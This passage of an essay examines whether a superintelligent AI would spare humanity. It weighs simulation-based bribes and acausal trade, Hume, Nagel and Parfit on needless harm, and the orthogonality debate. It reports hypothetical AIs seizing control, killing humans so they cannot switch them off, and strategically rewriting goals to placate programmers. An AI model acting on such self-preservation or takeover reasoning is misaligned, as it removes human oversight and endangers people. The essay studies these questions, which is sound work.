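|---|---|---|
| One planet | One planet | 9 planets |
| A month's delay | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 60 billion stars |
| A year's delay | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7 galaxies |
| A year's delay, with aliens expanding | 10⁻⁸ | 360 galaxies |

Matolcsi accepts that the simulators might have to offer this much, and says they should find out how much each AI expects to lose, then offer more than that. Even 360 galaxies is less than one part in ten million of what a successful civilisation would own.

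An AI with modest goals would be easier to persuade to leave Earth alone. If it only wanted to survive, or to finish one large but limited task, it would lose very little by sparing Earth and could lose everything if simulators switched it off. Matolcsi thinks such an AI might even hand power to a successor that shared human goals, in return for a guarantee of its own survival.

The AI might also not believe any of this. Matolcsi lists the possibility that it ignores simulations and prefers the planet in front of it to a reward from beings it has never seen. Politically shrewd people often react to such arguments this way.

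### Trade between parties who never meet

Matolcsi says that his proposal is basically a form of acausal trade, which is cooperation between parties who can't communicate or affect each other, and who act only on predictions of what the other will do. Suppose Anna lives in the valley where Ben's grandfather is buried, and Ben lives in the valley where Anna's is. They can't contact each other, but each knows the other's character very well. Anna will tend Ben's grandfather's grave only if she predicts that Ben is tending her grandfather's, and Ben reasons the same way. If both predict well, they will both tend the graves, although neither has made an offer or a payment.

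Similarly, humans who succeeded in one world might give resources to an AI's goals because they predict that this kind of AI spares humans in worlds where it wins. This changes the calculation. Let q be the share of such worlds in which humans succeed, and R the total fraction of their resources that they give away. An AI that cares about the total amount of what it wants across all worlds gains by sparing humans when q × R > (1 − q) × c.

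The number of simulations drops out of the calculation, so the humans could run one simulation and give the AI ten million planets, or run a million and give it ten planets for each. Soares says in a comment on Matolcsi's essay that the number therefore doesn't matter, and Matolcsi agrees for this kind of AI. But he thinks the first AI to take power may not reason like this. It might follow causal decision theory, which tells an agent to consider only the effects its own action could have. Such an AI would ignore a trade with a distant world, but it would still want to please simulators who could be watching it. Many simulations with small rewards would influence it more than one with a huge reward, because the AI would be more likely to be in a simulation.

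Training may not produce an AI that trades acausally. An agent may do better by its own standards if it reasons this way, but *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that it doesn't follow that such agents gain more resources or that competition favours them. Redwood Research lists acausal trade among the possible reasons for an AI to keep humans alive, but adds that it isn't obvious the AI would care about it.

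In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano also mentions evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere are choosing. If it helps others while giving up very little, it can expect that many agents like it are doing the same, some of them for its benefit. Christiano thinks this would be enough to make an AI care a tiny bit about anything that matters a lot to an evolved civilisation. Soares replies that the idea has looked like mumbo-jumbo to him whenever he has tried to examine it, though he hadn't yet written out why.

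### Would the survivors pay?

The people who are supposed to give up planets would already be safe. Soares doubts that they would want to, because they could use them to create more happy lives of their own. He guesses that one big universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, since people can enjoy themselves more together than apart. Matolcsi concedes that a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being, should reject the deal, because accepting it would mean giving up ten planets full of happy people to save one.

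But total utilitarians wouldn't have to take part. Matolcsi imagines the reachable universe divided equally among the eight billion people now alive. If the AI's loss is one part in a hundred million, the shares of 80 people would cover it, assuming that humans succeed in about half of all worlds. If they succeed in only one world in a thousand, the AI needs a thousand times as much, which would take the shares of about 80,000 people, or one in a hundred thousand. Redwood Research likewise thinks nearly everyone might prefer to use their resources for something else, but that contributions from a tiny fraction of people could be enough.

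Matolcsi promises in the essay to contribute his own share if he lives to see such a future. Several readers doubted that this promise means anything. One compared it to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever gets rich, which he ignores once he grows up. Matolcsi answered that if the child had promised only a hundred-millionth of his money, the rich adult probably would buy the toys. Another reader replied that such a small fraction may seem trivial now only because people soon run out of useful things to buy, which wouldn't be true of someone trying to fill galaxies with happy lives.

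One commenter points out that the AI wouldn't know whether the promise would hold either, and argues that it would assume an even chance and still take the deal. The expected reward would halve, but those promising it could offer twice as much to compensate. That works as long as the AI thinks there is a reasonable chance they will keep the promise. The promise matters mainly as evidence, since the AI might read the essay and learn that some humans meant to reward it.

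### Other bidders

An AI that suspects it is in a simulation still has to guess what the simulators want. Soares sees no particular reason to expect them to reward it for sparing humans. They might want to see how well it achieved its own goals, or have some purpose nobody has thought of. Matolcsi replies that a simulation of Earth just before superintelligence was most likely made by someone with a special interest in Earth. The descendants of humans are an obvious candidate, and he thinks they would have at least as good a reason to run one as an AI would.

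A reader pointed out that AIs could run simulations too. After wiping out humanity, an AI could create huge numbers of simulated young AIs and reward none of them for restraint. A real young AI would expect this and conclude it was more likely to be in one of those simulations than in one run by humans, so p would fall. These simulations could be short and crude, and if AIs usually win, they would have far more resources to run them than the few humans who succeed.

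Matolcsi thinks the AI would have to offer more than the humans do, not just run more simulations. If humans offer ten planets for sparing Earth, the AI would have to offer other AIs more than ten for not sparing it. But an AI that values every planet equally gains only one planet by taking Earth, so it wouldn't give up ten for it. This is a good answer for an AI that adds up results across all worlds. It is weaker for an AI that considers only how likely it is to be in a human simulation, because creating many simulated copies that get no reward for sparing Earth would lower that likelihood.

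Soares also expects competing offers from AIs in other worlds. For example, one might want staples and offer to turn two of its planets into paperclips if a paperclip-loving AI turns one planet into staples. If the paperclip-loving AI could use Earth for this, sparing Earth would mean giving up two planets' worth of paperclips instead of one. Like the person trying to sell Arnault an Oreo, humans would have to beat the competing offer. They could still do so by offering ten planets, but one and a half would no longer be enough.

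The humans also have to work out what the AI wants. Soares notes that an AI might like giant gold obelisks instead of paperclips, and humans who had never met it would have trouble guessing that. In Matolcsi's version, though, the AI is running in their simulation, so they can look at its goals before rewarding it. If it wanted to do something cruel with its ten planets, Matolcsi would try to agree on a different reward, and he accepts that sometimes no deal would be possible.

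Soares considers some versions of the plan threats. If an AI cared only about its own experiences, people could create many copies of it and make life worse for the ones that disobeyed. He expects a sensible agent to ignore such threats, because giving in attracts more of them. Matolcsi agrees that nobody should threaten the AI, but he doesn't think his deal is a threat. Copies that refuse it would still get a computer to run on, and he wants every one of them to end up glad that it exists.

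### Too few survivors

Soares's most serious doubt is about q, the share of worlds in which humans succeed. He describes these worlds using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which each possible outcome of a quantum event happens in a separate branch of reality. The hope is that humans in the branches where they succeeded will pay for humans in the branches where they didn't.

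But even if someone gives humanity a 20 per cent chance of success, it doesn't follow that humans succeed in 20 per cent of branches. A doctor who hasn't seen the test results might give a patient an even chance of living, but if the patient has a fatal disease, he dies in almost every branch that starts from that day. Soares suspects that humanity likewise succeeds in either almost all branches or almost none, and that we just don't know which.

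He supposes, for example, that a doomed humanity was 75 lucky coin tosses away from success. Humans would then survive in only one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about one in 4 × 10²². He says the survivors would struggle to buy even one star for the others if they spent everything they had. With the 4 × 10²⁰ stars assumed earlier, their whole universe would buy about a hundredth of a star. By mass this is still about 3,500 Earths, so they could pay for the planet itself, but not for a month's delay, for which the AI would want about 600 billion times what they owned.

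Matolcsi and another commenter argue that the share can't be that small. Which people are born depends on tiny chance events, so a few quantum accidents decades ago could have added or removed any particular AI safety researcher. If one researcher's work improves humanity's chances by even one in ten billion, changing those few accidents changes the share of good branches by far more than one in 2⁷⁵. They say anyone who believes the smaller number should give up on AI safety and buy malaria nets. Soares replies that the argument holds if one goes back decades, when small changes could have produced a different population. He doubts that it holds over the last few years before a disaster, and his most extreme figures were for people who can already hear the AI's factories coming.

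The deal would have a serious problem even if humanity survived in one branch in ten billion. The survivors would have to give up about 17 per cent of everything they owned to make up for a month's delay, and all of it wouldn't be enough to make up for a year's. If humanity survived in one branch in a million, making up for a month's delay would take less than a fifty-thousandth of the survivors' resources. So Matolcsi's proposal can work when humanity's odds are very bad, but not at the odds Soares considers likely if we are already doomed.

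Including people whose history split from ours longer ago adds survivors, but Soares thinks these survivors would be less useful to us. If the split happened last year, they would include our friends and near copies of ourselves, and they would badly want to save us. After two centuries apart, they would be strangers with a vast number of other doomed populations to help, and they would find it hard to tell which of those had really existed.

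### Selling humans to aliens

The resources offered in exchange for restraint could also come from species that have nothing to do with Earth. Some commenters on Matolcsi's essay imagine an insurance pool in which every civilisation that builds a safe superintelligence contributes resources to rescue those that fail. One guesses that evolved species control about half of all resources, and argues that the pool could still help if they controlled only a thousandth. Soares thinks the contributions would have to be large, because civilisations tend to fail for the same reasons and the few that succeed would have to rescue all the others.

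He finds it more plausible that an AI would sell humans to aliens it actually met. In his discussion with Christiano beneath *But why would the AI kill us?*, he agrees that an AI might scan people's brains, store the scans, and later find a buyer who wanted to revive the people. Storing scans would take much less effort than keeping eight billion people alive, so the hope of a sale gives the AI a reason to keep only the scans, unless it expects buyers to pay more for living people. The AI might also have to wait a long time for a buyer, since Matolcsi estimates that the nearest expanding aliens are at least 100 million light years away. Even if both sides set out now at nearly the speed of light, they wouldn't meet for 50 million years, and an impatient AI would give almost no weight to a payment so far in the future.

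A reader of Redwood Research's post thinks these routes are unlikely to work. He puts about 1 per cent on acausal trade with humans in other branches, and 5 to 10 per cent on trade of any kind with aliens. Many aliens might be kind, he says, but most kind aliens could create a trillion happy beings somewhere else instead. They would trade for human survival only if they minded that humans in particular had gone. Redwood Research is more hopeful, because a few aliens who did mind could be enough.

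Soares and Matolcsi continued their argument in private after Matolcsi offered to bet on how a panel of judges would rule. Soares then withdrew one of his objections, that distant aliens would waste their efforts simulating imaginary civilisations because they couldn't know which ones really existed. Matolcsi persuaded him that the aliens could wait until a real species in their own territory was about to launch a dangerous AI, and then test that AI. But Soares says this makes the simulation unnecessary, because the aliens could show themselves and buy the species openly.

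Soares still doesn't find this very comforting. People who say they would rescue a doomed alien species rarely add "but only if it would have done the same for us." They would do it out of kindness, and according to their own ideas of what is good for aliens. Soares expects that a buyer of humanity would often act the same way, and might change humans to suit its own tastes.

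## Hume's gouty toe: is needless harm irrational?

If harming people for almost no gain were a mistake in reasoning, any agent that reasoned well enough would avoid it without needing an incentive. Philosophers debated whether it is a mistake long before anyone worried about machines. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined a man out walking who comes across someone with gout, a disease that makes the joints of the foot swell and hurt. Hume asked whether the man, if he had no quarrel with the sufferer, would tread on his toes as willingly as on the hard pavement.

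Hume thinks nobody would step on another person's gouty toes as willingly as on the pavement. However selfish a man is, he can step on the pavement just as easily, and he would rather not hurt anyone when he has nothing of his own at stake.

### A preference too weak to lift a finger

Hume wants to avoid the dispute about how selfish people are, so he assumes as little kindness as he can. He asks readers to grant only that humans have "some particle of the dove" mixed in with the wolf and the serpent. Even if this kindness were too weak to move a hand or a finger, he says, it would still produce a "cool preference" for helping over harming when everything else is equal.

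In the terms used earlier, this is a weight w barely above zero, and it decides what the walker does because the cost share c is exactly zero. If he had to take one extra step to avoid the toes, so small a weight might not be enough to make him take it, since a feeling too weak to move a finger is presumably too weak to move a leg. Hume thinks most people's kindness is much stronger than this and often affects what they do, but the gouty toe example alone doesn't prove it.

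Hume is also describing humans. He asks how anyone "who wears a human heart" could be wholly indifferent to others, and he imagines an absolutely malicious creature that would enjoy whatever made people miserable. Such a creature would look for gouty toes to step on. Hume doubts that any human has ever been so malicious, and suspects that even Nero acted from constant fear and resentment.

The walker and the malicious creature could know exactly the same facts. In the appendix *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, Hume argues that we learn what an action will do by reasoning, but need feeling to care about the result. The walker learns by reasoning that his boot will hurt the man. He steps aside because he also has some feeling for other people's happiness, and without it he wouldn't care about the harm. Hume thinks every chain of reasons for acting ends in a feeling. A man exercises to stay healthy,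 and he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason why he hates pain.

Hume compares two killers. When Oedipus killed Laius, he didn't know that Laius was his father, and better information would have shown him what he was doing. Nero knew that Agrippina was his mother when he killed her. More information wouldn't have changed what he did, because he already had all of it. He lacked the feelings that would have stopped him.

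### The scratched finger

Hume seems to contradict this kindness in his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*. In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he writes that it is "not contrary to reason" for him to want the whole world destroyed rather than get a scratch on his finger.

Hume reaches this conclusion by asking what could make a desire unreasonable. Beliefs can be false because they represent the world and may misrepresent it. A desire represents nothing, any more than being thirsty does, so it can't be false. Hume says we can loosely call a desire unreasonable in only two cases. One is when it rests on a false belief, as when someone longs for a fruit he wrongly thinks is delicious. The other is when he chooses means that won't get him what he wants. A man who prefers the world's destruction to a scratch need not have made either mistake.

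Hume next says it is also not contrary to reason for him to choose his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest uneasiness. On his account, reason doesn't tell anyone to prefer himself, so the passage isn't a defence of selfishness, though readers often take it as one.

Hume's finger and toe examples are consistent. People would in fact prefer not to step on the gouty toe, but the finger example shows that someone with the opposite preference wouldn't have reasoned badly. Hume can also explain why kindness so often feels like good sense. Some desires, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that people barely notice them and mistake them for conclusions of reason. The walker who steps around the gouty toes feels no rush of pity, so he may well think he is just being reasonable.

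A Humean can still call some needless harm irrational. If the walker cares a little about strangers and treads on one because he wasn't looking, he has failed to get something he wanted and could have had without giving anything up. A walker who didn't care about strangers at all wouldn't be making that mistake.

### Creatures that can't resist

Hume also considered what this kind of feeling would do for creatures at our mercy. He imagines a rational species living among humans, but so much weaker in body and mind that it could never resist us or retaliate when provoked. The laws of humanity would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but we would owe them no justice, and they would have no rights or property. They would keep their possessions only by our permission, and our "compassion and kindness" would be their only protection.

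Hume denies justice to creatures that can't hit back because he thinks people keep its rules only where the rules are useful. Rules of property help rough equals who live together and have to share scarce things. The strong would gain nothing by keeping such rules with these weaker creatures. Similarly, Hume says that a being that could supply all its own needs and loved only itself would put itself before every other being whenever it could.

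Hume also says property depends on scarcity. If nature gave everyone more than they could ever want, nobody would have invented it, because anyone who lost something could pick up another just as good. But he is imagining abundance for everyone. When only the stronger side has plenty, it can easily get elsewhere whatever it doesn't take from the weaker side, while the weaker side can't replace what it loses.

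Hume knew that gentle usage could fail. Europeans, he says, were so superior in power to the "Indians" that they imagined themselves in this position, and threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". Unlike the walker, the Europeans had land and labour to gain, so their conduct doesn't refute the gouty toe example. It does show that people can rely on kindness much less once somebody wants what they have.

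### The man who would not sleep

Hume's friend Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), doubted that such a faint feeling could restrain anyone who had something to lose. He imagines how a humane man in Europe would react to news that an earthquake had swallowed China. The man would say he was very sorry, reflect on how precarious life is, perhaps wonder about the effect on trade, and then go back to his business or his pleasures. He would lie awake tonight if he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow, but he would sleep soundly after the deaths of a hundred million people he had never seen.

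Smith then asks whether this man would let the hundred million die to keep his finger. Smith thinks the idea would horrify the man, and that the world has never produced a villain capable of it. The man's distress can't explain why he would refuse the exchange, because he feels far more distress about his finger than about all those deaths.

Smith thinks benevolence is also too weak to restrain the man, and calls it a "feeble spark" in this setting. He credits "reason, principle, conscience", or "the man within", instead. We learn to look at our own conduct as an impartial spectator would. We then see that we are one person in a multitude, no better than anyone else, and that someone who put his finger before all those lives would deserve everyone's resentment. The man restrains himself because he wants to be honourable and not just to seem so.

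Elsewhere in the book, Smith traces our first perceptions of right and wrong to feeling and says reason can't make anything agreeable for its own sake, so he isn't claiming a victory for reason over feeling. He also says that someone who had grown up entirely alone could no more think about the merit of his own conduct than about the beauty of his own face, because he would have no mirror for either. Conscience is a much stronger restraint than Hume's cool preference, and can outweigh the wish to save one's own finger, but it works on someone who has lived among people and wants to deserve their good opinion.

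### "How would you like it?"

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel (1970), in *The Possibility of Altruism*, argued that reason does require concern for others, whatever a person feels. He used Hume's example of the gouty toes to make his case. Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, explains that Nagel's central idea appears in the question people ask someone who is tormenting a stranger, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" Applied to the toes, the argument has four steps.

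1. Suppose a stranger is treading on your gouty toes. You would resent it as well as dislike it.
2. In resenting it, you think the stranger has a reason to stop, which is that he is hurting you.
3. The stranger doesn't know you. If your pain gives him a reason, it must do so because it is a person's pain, and not because it is yours.
4. Other people are persons too. So their pain gives you a reason to keep off their toes.

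A Humean can refuse the first step. Hume lists resentment, along with benevolence, among the instincts that nature planted in us, so he would treat it as one more feeling. A creature without that instinct could hate being trodden on but resent it no more than it would resent a falling roof tile. *Why Should I Care About Morality?* describes Gyges, who can press a button that kills a remote stranger and earns him £10. Asked how he would like it if someone pressed such a button on him, he replies that he would hate it. But the argument can't start unless he also thinks that the person pressing the button would have a reason not to.

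The third step is open to doubt as well, because two different rules could lie behind your complaint. Korsgaard sets out the distinction for happiness, and it works the same way for pain:

- Everyone has a reason to prevent his or her own pain.
- Everyone has a reason to prevent anyone's pain.

Both rules treat everyone alike, but under the first, the man with gout has a reason to move his foot and the walker has no reason to avoid stepping on it. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative, and call reasons that everyone shares agent-neutral. An egoist can follow the first rule consistently as long as he doesn't expect strangers to care about his toes.

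Nagel replies that such a person can't be thinking of himself as one person among others who are equally real. When he judges "I have a reason to move my foot", the judgement itself inclines him to move it. Suppose he then considers the same scene from outside, as something happening to a person who happens to be him. If judging that this person has a reason to move his foot doesn't incline him to move it at all, he must be judging something different in the two cases, although the facts are the same. Thomas describes this in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest* as a charge of solipsism, the belief that one is the only conscious being.

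It is hard to show that someone who is indifferent to another person's pain fails to see that person as real. Torturers believe that their victims feel pain, since they set out to cause it. Someone can accept that another person suffers exactly as he does, and that the sufferer has every reason to want the suffering to stop, without himself wanting it to stop. Calling this a failure to see the other person as real assumes that seeing a person as real includes caring about him, which is what Nagel set out to prove.

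Other philosophers have also found the proof inadequate. Powell (2005), in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism*, argues that it fails and that any argument of its kind must fail. Rachels (2002) examined several arguments against egoism in Nagel's style and rejected all but one. The exception appeals to introspection. When I am in pain, I seem to have a reason to end it that doesn't depend on the pain being mine. Rachels thinks this gives some grounds for rejecting egoism, though it doesn't prove egoism false.

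Nagel later relied on a more direct appeal. In *The limits of objectivity*, he imagines a man in hospital with severe burns. The man understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, and why his groaning neighbour's pain gives the neighbour a reason to take one. But he asks how the neighbour's pain could give anyone else a reason to want the neighbour to have a painkiller, a question Nagel calls crazy.

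As in Hume's example of the gouty toe, the patient gives up nothing, since he can keep his own painkiller and still want his neighbour to have one. Most people will agree with Nagel that the question is crazy. Nagel thinks so because the pain plainly gives everyone a reason to want it relieved. Hume could say that it sounds crazy because hardly any human is cold enough to ask it. Both would expect us to react this way, so the example doesn't decide between them.

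By the time of *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel no longer believed that every personal reason is also a reason for everyone else. Korsgaard gives his example of a man who wants to climb Kilimanjaro. The wish may give him a good reason to climb, but it doesn't give other people a reason to help him. But Nagel still insisted that suffering is bad "and not just for the sufferer", so even his narrower view gives people a reason not to tread on someone else's gouty toes. According to *Reflections of a Moral Realist* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, Nagel's later book *Moral Feelings, Moral Reality, and Moral Progress* takes for granted that people matter and examines how they matter.

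### Reasons that two people share

Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, describes two ways a reason could belong to everyone. In the first, pain is bad in itself and gives us all reasons as the Sun gives us all light, because it is simply there. She prefers the second, which she calls intersubjectivism. On this view, your pain is bad for you first, and becomes a reason for me because of how we relate to each other. Such reasons wouldn't exist in a world where no one could reason.

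Korsgaard developed the case in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). In one of her examples, a student comes to a teacher's office wanting to talk, but the teacher is busy, so they look for an hour that suits both. They decide together, and each treats the other's commitments as counting towards the decision. She argues that all reasons are public in this way, much as Wittgenstein argued that no language could be private. If you tell me to stop because I am hurting you, I can't hear your words as mere noise. Once I understand them as a reason, I have begun to take you into account. I may still carry on, but I now need a reason good enough to set against yours.

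A chess player, however, understands her opponent's reasons for attacking her king and has no reason to help. A Humean will say that reasons are public only in that anyone can understand them, and that understanding a reason doesn't give someone a reason to act on it. Korsgaard could point out that the two players share some reasons. They agreed to play by the rules, and they would stop the game if one of them fell ill. But they are people who sat down together, and her theory depends on that kind of relationship.

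Korsgaard herself asks why everyone should have to share values that arise from human relations, since friendships and marriages create reasons only for the people in them. Hume's strong and weak species would be a hard case, because he thinks their dealings are too unequal to count as society. Korsgaard might reply that being able to speak to each other is enough of a relationship. That works if the stronger party listens as the teacher does, but it could instead understand every word and use it only to predict what the weaker party will do next, without deliberating with anyone.

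### Agony on a Tuesday

The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued against the Humean view with an example about a person's attitude to his own pain. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he describes a man who cares about his future like anyone else, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, and he knows that the agony will be just as bad on a Tuesday and that he will be the one who suffers it. Parfit thinks this preference is plainly irrational.

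*On What Matters* (2011) turns the thought into a general argument:

1. Suppose all our reasons depend on what we want, or on what we would want after thinking carefully about all the facts.
2. Someone could think carefully about all the facts and still have no desire to avoid a future period of agony.
3. He would then have no reason to avoid it.
4. But he does have a reason, because of what agony is like.
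5. So some reasons don't depend on what we want.

Other people's agony is like ours, and Parfit thinks it gives us reasons too. He thinks a person choosing between his own good and a greater good for strangers can often rationally choose either. But if the strangers would lose their lives and the person would lose almost nothing by saving them, his own interest isn't a good enough reason to let them die.

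Some Humeans reject the fourth step. In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Sharon Street argues that the man seems irrational only because we don't imagine him in enough detail. If his attitudes were consistent, he would be very strange, but he wouldn't be making a mistake. He might book all his dental work for Tuesdays and go without anaesthetic to save money, knowing that he will scream on the day but not being bothered by that now.

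Street's answer is consistent but hard to believe, and Parfit seems more convincing here. Most people find it obvious that the coming agony gives the man a reason to change his appointment. But an egoist can agree that agony gives a reason to the person who will suffer it, whatever that person wants, and deny that it gives anyone else a reason. Parfit has to rely on a further intuition, much the same one that Nagel relied on in the hospital, to conclude that we also have reason to prevent other people's pain.

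Parfit also separates having a reason from being moved by it. He thinks truths about reasons are not truths about anyone's psychology. Someone could therefore know that he had a decisive reason to step around the gouty toes, feel no inclination to do so, and step on them. Parfit would call him irrational, but he would still have hurt the man with gout.

### What a trivial cost changes

People who harm others can usually offer an excuse, such as hunger, fear or their children's need for land. They have no such excuse when they could have avoided the harm with almost no effort. This matters a great deal if other people's pain gives us reasons to act, because even a theory that lets us heavily favour ourselves implies that Gyges shouldn't take a life for £10.

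But Gyges wants the £10 and has no competing desire, so he isn't making excuses. Like any indifferent agent, he would still press the button for a penny. If he were paid nothing, he would have no reason either to kill the stranger or to spare them.

The ease of avoiding harm can matter to someone who isn't sure who is right. Suppose the walker thinks there is one chance in a thousand that Nagel's argument works, and he very much wants to do whatever reason requires. Going round takes only half a step, so he should do it to avoid even that small risk of acting wrongly. He wouldn't cut off his own finger to avoid the same risk. But he already wants to do what reason requires, and that desire motivates him as kindness motivated Hume's walker. Without that desire, he could be certain that Nagel was right and still not care.

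Calling needless harm irrational could mean two things. It could mean, as it does for Parfit, that the person who does it fails to respond to a reason. That may well be true, but a superintelligence could go on failing in this way forever without making its plans any less effective. It could also mean that anyone who reasoned perfectly would be moved to stop. People who claim this still have to explain why a mind couldn't reason superbly about everything else and remain unmoved by the reason against needless harm.

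## The Go-playing superintelligence: does intelligence bring moral motives?

Machines already play Go better than any human, and people don't generally fear them for it. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) imagine a vastly improved version called AlphaGo+++, a superintelligence whose goal is to win at Go. It works out that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They ask why a machine clever enough to think of this would never also think that killing people is bad.

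They list thoughts that the usual argument for AI risk lets the machine have, and others that it seems to rule out.

| Thoughts the argument allows | Thoughts it seems to rule out |
|---|---|
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery |
| I can't win if I am turned off | Some things are more important than my winning at Go |
| The more I dominate the world, the better my chances | World domination may cause suffering and violate rights |
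| I should kill all humans to improve my chances | Killing all humans is bad, other things being equal |

Müller and Cannon think the line between the columns is arbitrary. An ordinary chess program has information only about the board, so it can't plot against anyone. To become dangerous, it would have to step back from the game and think about its power supply, its opponents and itself. People who step back like this can also reconsider whether to try to win. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

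Müller and Cannon also compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may give up a battle to win the war. An AI that could take over the world would have to think like the general. They see no reason it would stop before asking whether winning at Go was worth taking over the world.

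### What the orthogonality thesis says

The argument that Müller and Cannon attack has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which holds, in Bostrom's words, that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal".

"More or less" covers the exceptions described earlier, such as a mind too simple to hold a complicated goal. "In principle" limits the thesis to what is logically possible, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might not be easy. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then arguing as if hostile AI were likely, which needs its own evidence.

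The thesis also doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone without a desire. Bostrom gives three ways it could be true even if Hume was wrong:

- An agent could be moved by its moral beliefs but have some other desire strong enough to override them.
- An agent could become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that would move it.
- An agent could be so alien that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires.

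*General purpose intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis. It starts with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that would need impossible amounts of computing power, and argues that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist, including physically possible ones. It then argues that if humans can build an AI as intelligent as themselves, they can give it an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same is true of any superintelligence they build, directly or indirectly.

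Other powerful agents can limit this freedom. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a paperclip-making AI whose programmers might switch it off. It can't convince them with a promise, so it rewrites its goals to give their wishes real weight, and it still has those goals when it becomes powerful enough to ignore the programmers. But an AI that is already far stronger than everyone else has no reason to change its goals this way, and Miller and colleagues think the orthogonality thesis fully applies to it.

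### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon accept both premises but say that "intelligence" means something different in each. In the premise about losing control, it means general intelligence, the kind humans have, which includes thinking about which goals are worth having. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, the skill of achieving whatever goals one has. On their reading, the two premises can't be combined into a valid argument because the word changes meaning between them.

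They don't think the argument works even if "intelligence" has the same meaning throughout. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the Go machine may never consider anything beyond the game. If both are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because people reflect on their goals and change them. For example, someone brought up to count grains of sand could decide there were better ways to spend a life.

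Häggström, the mathematician who objected to Bostrom's plan for sparing the Milky Way, answers in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can't think of any kind of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal. Looking beyond the board helps a machine win at Go, so a good enough instrumental reasoner will do it.

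He agrees that a superintelligence could think about ethics, since it could think about anything humans can. But considering a claim is different from concluding that it is true. A more intelligent mind is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means bad for winning at Go, then killing all humans is not bad when the number of wins stays the same, and the machine will recognize this.

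"Bad" could instead mean breaking the Ten Commandments, or reducing the total of pleasure minus suffering. Häggström expects the machine to fully understand that killing everyone would be bad in these senses. He thinks it would probably react with "Yes, but so what", because it cares about Go.

He also explains why such a machine would rarely change its mind about what matters. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips wonders whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce, so keeping its present goal will nearly always win. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why so intelligent an AI couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more. Häggström replied that an AI that switched for that reason would have had a different goal all along, which was to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

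Häggström later admits that this reply is partly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can keep a fixed final goal, which is the point in dispute. He thinks people revise their goals because they don't know clearly what they want, and he compares the single-minded AI to a heroin addict who robs his mother. This explanation fits a single-minded AI better than one whose training left it with many conflicting wants, which would have more reason to reflect, as people do. The goals it reached would still depend on the wants it began with, and those might not include anything about humans.

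### Knowing what is right

The philosopher Leonard Dung makes a similar case in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024). Under the orthogonality thesis, intelligence is separate from goals, but greater intelligence could still improve moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and give excellent moral advice, and still not care what it ought to do.

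The evidence from people is mixed on whether intelligence and decency go together. In a summary of his paper, Dung repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists and intellectuals supported the Nazis, though Werner Heisenberg was a striking exception. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* gives examples of highly intelligent people whose ethics don't seem to have benefited much from their intelligence. Even a strong correlation in people would be weak evidence about AI, because those people all had human feelings to begin with.

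The philosopher Peter Railton suggests a deeper connection between intelligence and moral motives. Dung explains that Railton draws on evidence that psychopaths have cognitive as well as moral deficits. If learning to notice what matters morally is tied to learning to notice what matters in general, it might be hard to build a superintelligence that had only the second ability. Dung answers that an agent can be able to notice what matters morally without wanting to use that ability for other people's benefit.

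### What would have to be true

Intelligence alone would protect humans if all four of these claims were true:

1. Some moral claims are true, whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. A sufficiently intelligent AI would discover them.
3. Knowing them would move the AI to act on them.
4. They would tell the AI to spare the humans who already exist.

Häggström calls the combination of 1, 2 and 3 the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out. Being fairly confident of each claim isn't enough, because the probabilities multiply. Someone who gave them chances of 65, 90, 40 and 50 per cent, each assuming the earlier ones were true, should give all four together only about a 12 per cent chance.

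Philosophers disagree about several of these claims. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view in claim 1. Only 41 per cent favoured moral internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act wrong brings some motive not to do it. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the true share is probably lower.

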